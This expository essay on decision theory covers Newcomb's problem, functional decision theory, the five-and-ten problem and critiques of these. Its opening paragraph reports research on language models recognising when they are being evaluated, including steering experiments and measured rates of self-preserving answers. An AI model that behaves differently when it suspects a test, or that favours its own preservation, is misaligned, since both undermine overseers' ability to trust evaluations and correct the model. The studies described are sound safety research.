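The same difficulties arise when developers ask how a language model would behave if it did not suspect a test. Such a model could believe that it is in real use, or it could not consider the matter at all, so Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, use separate instructions for "not an evaluation" and "deployment". Editing the suspicion directly requires finding it first. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found a direction in each of six models that separated test prompts from ordinary conversations better than chance. It barely predicted when a model would mention a test, with correlations below 0.19, yet pushing activity along it could make models mention tests more. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*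 (2026), suppressing such a direction in one model left its rate of self-preserving answers nearly unchanged, while amplifying it lowered the rate from 56.7% to 39.9%. The model rarely used words that suggested suspicion to begin with (0.8%), so there may have been little to suppress, and the first result doesn't show that suspicion is unimportant. It is also hard to check whether an edit has removed the suspicion. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to add a special symbol to its answer when it recognized a test, and none of the methods they tried could reliably predict the symbol from the model's internal activity.

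## What if the choice follows from the agent's own program?

Suppose the delivery robot runs a deterministic program that chooses the side road whenever its sensor reports ice, and today the sensor reported ice. To ask what would have happened on the highway, we can override the robot's action or install a different program. Neither is the same as supposing that this program chose the highway given the same reading. What a program returns for a given input is a mathematical fact, like 6288 + 1048 = 7336, so supposing otherwise is a contradiction. An ordinary causal graph has equations for the events inside the machine that runs the program, but none for this mathematical fact, so an intervention has no equation to replace.

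Usually this causes no problems, because only the robot's own behaviour depends on what its program returns. Problems arise when something else depends on it too. Suppose two working calculators in different cities are both adding 6288 and 1048. If we tamper with one so that it shows 3159, the other still shows 7336, whereas if the sum itself were 3159, both would show 3159. An agent is in a similar position when it has a copy, or when someone has predicted its choice by studying its program. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, point out that people rarely meet exact copies of themselves, but that others can copy or inspect an AI system's code.

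### Newcomb's problem

The best-known case of this kind is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced in print in 1969. You face two boxes, a transparent one containing $1,000 and an opaque one containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already studied you and put the million in the opaque box only if she predicted that you would take only that box. Your utility is the money you get.

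If we condition on the act, your choice is evidence of what she predicted:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000.
- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

If we intervene on the act, your choice is not evidence about the prediction. Let p be the probability that the opaque box is full. Taking only the opaque box has an expected value of $1,000,000 × p, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is.

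Finally, we can intervene on the policy that the predictor read. Changing that policy from taking both boxes to taking one changes her prediction as well as your choice. The expected payoffs are again $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both.

Evidential decision theory uses the first calculation, and causal decision theory uses the second. They conflict even if the predictor is barely better than chance. If she is right with probability R, conditioning favours taking one box when 1,000,000R > 1,000,000(1 − R) + 1,000, or R > 0.5005.

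Conditioning on the act and intervening on the policy give the same recommendation here, but they give different ones in the smoking lesion problem, where a lesion makes people enjoy smoking and also tends to give them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. The lesion is a confounder, as Sjölander (2026) notes in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*. Conditioning counts against smoking, because smokers are more likely to have the lesion. Intervening on either the act or the policy favours smoking, because neither intervention changes who has the lesion.

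Defenders of conditioning reply that someone who already knows how much she wants to smoke learns nothing more about the lesion by lighting a cigarette. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) discusses a blackmail case that this reply doesn't cover. A homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor who knows whether the rumour is true sends her a letter demanding $1,000 only if either the house is clean and she will pay, or it has termites and she won't. Once she has the letter, paying would prove that the house is clean, so if she conditions on her act she pays, even though paying has no effect on whether there are termites.

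### Act, policy or program

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli put all three calculations on one graph by adding mechanism variables, the extra nodes for the rules that set the ordinary ones. An arrow runs from your policy Π to your decision D. Another runs from Π to the predictor's rule, and so on to her prediction. The three calculations are then

E[U | D = d], E[U | do(D = d)] and E[U | do(Π = π)].

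Conditioning on the decision gives information about the policy, and through the policy, about the prediction. Intervening on the decision cuts the arrow from the policy to the decision, which blocks that path. Intervening on the policy affects both the decision and the prediction, because the policy has an arrow to each.

In one variant of the problem, both boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts the million in the second box only if she predicts that you would take that box alone on seeing it full. Once you see the million, your decision is no further evidence about whether it is there, so conditioning on the act and intervening on it both favour taking both boxes. But someone with that policy usually finds the second box empty, and gets $11,000 on average. Someone who would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing the million, and take it otherwise, averages $990,010. To arrive at this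 better policy, an agent has to choose it without first conditioning on what it sees. Decision theorists call such an agent updateless.

In the second variant, you play a prisoner's dilemma against an agent with the same source code. Here "intervening on your policy" can mean two things. It might change how the code compiles on your machine, which leaves your twin's policy as it was, or it might change how the code compiles wherever it runs, which changes both. MacDermott and colleagues call the first notion of causality physical and the second logical, and classify theories by the choices they imply:

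| Calculation | Newcomb's problem | Both boxes transparent | Twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition on the act | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| Intervene on the act, physical graph | both boxes | both boxes | defect |
| Intervene on the act, logical graph | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| Condition on the policy | one box | one box | cooperate |
| Intervene on the policy, physical graph | one box | one box | defect |
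| Intervene on the policy, logical graph | one box | one box | cooperate |

(In the third row, the arrow between decision and policy runs the other way, on the idea that settling this decision settles what the program does.)

The table shows that Newcomb's problem itself doesn't require logical causality. If the predictor read your program, an ordinary physical change to the program before she read it would have changed her prediction. The last two rows differ only in the twin case.

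The graphs don't settle which of the six calculations an agent should use or where a logical graph would come from. To learn the effects of an act or a policy, one could assign it at random to similar agents, as long as the predictor couldn't foresee the assignment. But nobody can say, even in principle, which experiment would show what happens when a piece of code "compiles differently everywhere". MacDermott and colleagues suggest conditioning on the policy as a probable substitute. It needs only observational data, and they think it differs from the last row only in problems that may not be well defined, such as the smoking lesion.

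### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares proposed the theory that corresponds to the last row. An agent that follows functional decision theory asks which output of its own decision function would have the best consequences. If F is that function and x is the agent's input, the agent picks the action a with the highest

E[U | do(F(x) = a)].

The output of the agent's program, F(x), has its own node in the graph, with arrows to whatever depends on it. In Newcomb's problem, both your act and the prediction depend on this output, so the theory favours taking one box. In the smoking lesion problem, only your act depends on it, so the theory favours smoking.

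Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence. Two calculators working out the same sum depend on the same function even if nothing connects them. Both being pink would not create this kind of dependence, because painting one green would leave the other pink.

They wanted a general operator that takes any mathematical statement and gives what else would be different if it were true. They say it isn't clear how to define one, so their formula takes the graph as given. They describe finding a way to learn such graphs as perhaps the largest open problem for the theory. Imagining that the agent ran a different program doesn't avoid the problem, because the predictor studied the agent's actual program. One would also have to imagine her predicting as if the actual program behaved like the different one, which raises the same question.

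The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the paper for a journal and published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory*. In ordinary mathematics, everything follows from a falsehood. If the function in fact returns "one box", then supposing that it returns "both boxes" implies that the opaque box is empty, that it is full, and that it contains a round square. If the agent tries to block these inferences by staying certain of basic arithmetic, its probabilities become incoherent, because basic arithmetic implies that the supposition is false. Schwarz also asks whether the function's outputs in other decision problems stay the same under this supposition. If they don't, the theory may recommend an act because of advantages that a different act would have in a different problem.

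In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill asks which predictors count as running your decision function or something like it. Suppose the predictor knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. She isn't running anything like your decision function, so the theory would seem to treat her as it treats the lesion and favour taking both boxes. But a continuous range of cases connects her to a predictor who simulates your every thought, and somewhere in that range a tiny change would have to reverse the theory's advice.

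MacAskill also doubts that there is a fact about which function a machine computes. A foreign calculator might put a minus sign in front of a result exactly when ours doesn't. It computes a different function from ours if the sign marks negative numbers there too, but the same function if the sign marks positive numbers, and nothing in the circuits determines which it marks.

MacAskill gives an example with two open boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will burn you to death if you take that box. The right one is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion cases put the bomb on the left because she predicted that you would take the right box, and she wrote a note saying so. Under functional decision theory, you should take the left box. An agent whose function returns "left" almost always finds no bomb there and saves $100, so "left" has the higher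 expected value unless you value your life at more than 10²⁶ dollars. MacAskill regards this as a refutation of the theory, because you can see the bomb. Yudkowsky and Soares accept the same reasoning in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, where it means leaving behind $1,000 that you can see.

They respond to the difficulty of supposing impossibilities by saying that mathematicians comfortably discuss what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. This helps an agent that hasn't yet worked out what its program will do. It helps less once the agent knows, just as a mathematician who has found a proof no longer treats the alternative as open.

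### Taking five dollars instead of ten

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses the five-and-ten problem to show what can go wrong when an agent knows its own program. An agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it wants as much money as possible. It knows its own code and knows that it gets whichever bill it takes. It searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the $5 I get x, and if I take the $10 I get y". If it finds such a proof with x greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

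Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0".

1. Suppose that P has a proof within reach of the search. The agent finds it and, since 5 is greater than 0, takes the $5.
2. The agent then gets $5, so the first half of P is true.
3. The agent does not take the $10. In logic, "if A then B" is false only when A is true and B is false, so "if it takes the $10 it gets $0" is true as well.
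4. Therefore, if P is provable, P is true. This follows from the agent's code and the rule for payment, so the agent's own proof system can establish it.
5. Löb's theorem states that if a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P. So P does have a proof, and an agent that searches for long enough finds it and takes the $5.

Every step of the proof is valid, and the agent believes nothing false. "If it takes the $10, it gets $0" is true only because the agent doesn't take the $10, and "if it takes the $10, it gets a million" is true for the same reason. The mistake is to use such a conditional to judge what an action would cause, and further thought won't correct it because the proof contains no error.

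Agents that reason with probabilities have a related problem. If an agent is certain that it won't take the $10, it has to divide zero by zero to condition on taking it.

### Repairs and their costs

One could have the agent search for proofs about what its actions lead to, trying short proofs first, and act on the first one it finds. It then takes the $10, since the payment rule gives a very short proof that taking the $10 yields $10. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that misleading proofs can also be short, and don't get much longer as the world gets harder to predict. In a complicated world, the agent may find a misleading proof first. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives a counterexample to the more general idea that a proof's length shows which conditionals to trust.

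Another repair makes the agent do whatever it can prove that it won't do. Suppose it could prove that taking the $10 yields $0. It can also prove from the payment rule that taking the $10 yields $10, so it could prove that it won't take the $10. The new rule would then make it take the $10, and its proof system would have proved something false. A sound system therefore can't prove that taking the $10 yields $0. But an agent with this rule deliberately keeps itself from knowing what it will do. It isn't clear that an agent free to rewrite its code would keep the rule, which is also hard to extend to probabilities.

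No agent can be sure that its hardware will work, but Yudkowsky and Soares show that this small uncertainty is not always enough. In their example, an agent can take either $1 or $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray makes it do the opposite of what it would otherwise have done, and it then needs a check-up that costs $1,000. If the agent is nearly certain that it will take the $1, it expects to take the $100 only if a ray has struck, so it values that choice at $100 − $1,000 = −$900. It therefore takes the $1, which confirms its expectation.

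A more promising idea is to make the agent try each action occasionally, at moments it can't predict, so that its expectations come from experience. But these trials are randomised experiments, so they measure the effect of an act, not of a policy. Suppose a program normally takes one box in Newcomb's problem but sometimes takes both at random, and the predictor can foresee only its normal behaviour. Leaving aside her rare mistakes, the program gets $1,000,000 when it takes one box and $1,001,000 when it takes both, so it learns to take both. The predictor then leaves the opaque box empty, so the program normally gets $1,000, and gets nothing when it randomly takes one box. At both stages, the data correctly show that taking both boxes earns $1,000 more than taking one.

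Demski and Garrabrant make the same point with a job interview. An applicant for a security guard job is interviewed by someone who can read her source code. She might profit from a single unpredictable theft, but a policy of stealing would keep her from getting the job.

Updateless agents avoid this by doing what their earlier selves would have wanted to commit to. In another of Demski and Garrabrant's examples, Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. Showing a low card costs her nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob knows that a hidden card is high, so she loses $1 whenever she draws a high card, or 50 cents on average. If she never shows a card, Bob always says 1/2 and she loses 25 cents. An updateless Alice therefore keeps a low card hidden. This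 works only if her earlier self foresaw every situation she might face, and a learning agent keeps meeting possibilities it hadn't thought of.

Another approach is to change the agent's logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) identifies the assumptions about knowledge and belief that lead to Löb's theorem, such as that an agent who knows something also knows that it knows it. Many standard models of agents include these assumptions and become inconsistent when the agent can form sentences about its own beliefs. The paper offers two logics that avoid the theorem. An agent that uses one of them avoids this particular problem, but it still needs a rule for working out what would happen if it took an action that it won't take.

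*Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* mentions a proposal to erase some of the information about the agent before considering its options. This avoids the contradiction, but somebody has to decide what to erase, including whether to erase what the predictor knows about the agent. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) makes this kind of decision explicit for games. Game theorists normally assume that if one agent changes its policy, the others keep theirs. The paper instead has the modeller supply a shared assumption about how the agents' policies depend on one another, and shows that mutual cooperation can then be an equilibrium in a single prisoner's dilemma.

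### The case for intervening on the act

Many causal decision theorists would say that none of this requires a new kind of supposition, because intervening on the act already solves the five-and-ten problem. We set the action to "take the $10" and leave the payment rule alone. The agent then gets $10, regardless of what it can prove about itself.

Demski and Garrabrant agree that this is easy from outside. They object that when we draw such a graph, we have already divided the world into an agent and everything else, and that an agent inside the world has to make that division itself. Soares and Fallenstein raise a similar objection in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), where they accept a separate node for the action as a practical expedient but doubt that it always lets an agent identify the best action. The division is clearer for a robot whose engineers built a channel for motor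 commands.

Yudkowsky and Soares also object that causal decision theorists have to imagine an impossibility of their own, in which the act changes but the output of the decision function stays the same. Schwarz denies this, because when we suppose that you took one box, we also suppose that your decision process ended in taking one box. For a program, the change can be as small as the miracles in the last section. One event in the processor goes differently, and no mathematical fact has to change.

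We still have to say what else stays the same. In *Sobel's strictly causal decision theory*, Schwarz describes a conditional that Jordan Howard Sobel used for this purpose. "If I did A, B would be the case" is true if B is already the case and would remain so, or if A would cause B. On this reading, an empty box stays empty whatever you do. Another post on the same blog, *Why would you do that?*, warns against letting the agent's motives vary with the act. Suppose you are afraid of heights and stay away from a cliff edge. If you had gone to the edge, perhaps you wouldn't have been afraid and might have enjoyed the view, but it doesn't follow that you should have gone.

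The most familiar argument against taking both boxes is that people who do so end up poor. Schwarz replies that people who take one box do better overall because they more often face a full box. Among people who face a full box, those who take both get $1,000 more, and the same is true among those who face an empty one. An engineer who programs an agent before the prediction can affect what goes into the box, so causal decision theory recommends programming the agent to take one box.

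Sjölander complains that writers often say one theory outperforms another without defining performance. He proposes to measure it by imagining that someone enforces a theory across a whole population. In Newcomb's problem, the result would depend on whether the theory was enforced before or after the prediction. *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* says the debate is at an impasse and suggests reading functional decision theory as an account of commitment. On that reading, much of the conflict disappears, because which policy to commit to and which act to choose now are different questions.

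Causal decision theory also has awkward cases, such as one in which Death has perfectly predicted whether you will be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow and will be waiting there. Intervening on your act keeps Death's location fixed, so one city always seems to offer at least a 50% chance of survival. If you follow the theory, you would therefore refuse to pay $1 for a truly random coin that Death can't predict, even though it would give you a real 50% chance and you know you will otherwise die. Yudkowsky and Soares call this wildly irrational. Schwarz replies that most causal decision theorists don't accept that their theory goes wrong in such cases.

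In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, the statistician Radford Neal (2026) defends the causal view by asking how a predictor could work. He argues that a predictor using present-day methods could exploit statistical patterns in people's choices and be accurate enough that conditioning on your choice favours taking one box. He thinks you should clearly take both in those cases, because the boxes are already filled and nothing you think now can affect their contents.

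Neal argues that a nearly perfect predictor could succeed only by simulating your thoughts, and that if a simulated mind is conscious, you can't tell whether you are the person or the simulation. If you are the simulation, choosing one box causes the predictor to fill it. Suppose you give each possibility a probability of 1/2 and care about what the real person gets. If you intervene on the act, taking one box then gains 0.5 × $1,000,000 and loses 0.5 × $1,000, an expected advantage of $499,500. The calculation treats whether you are the simulation as another latent variable, so it supposes nothing impossible.
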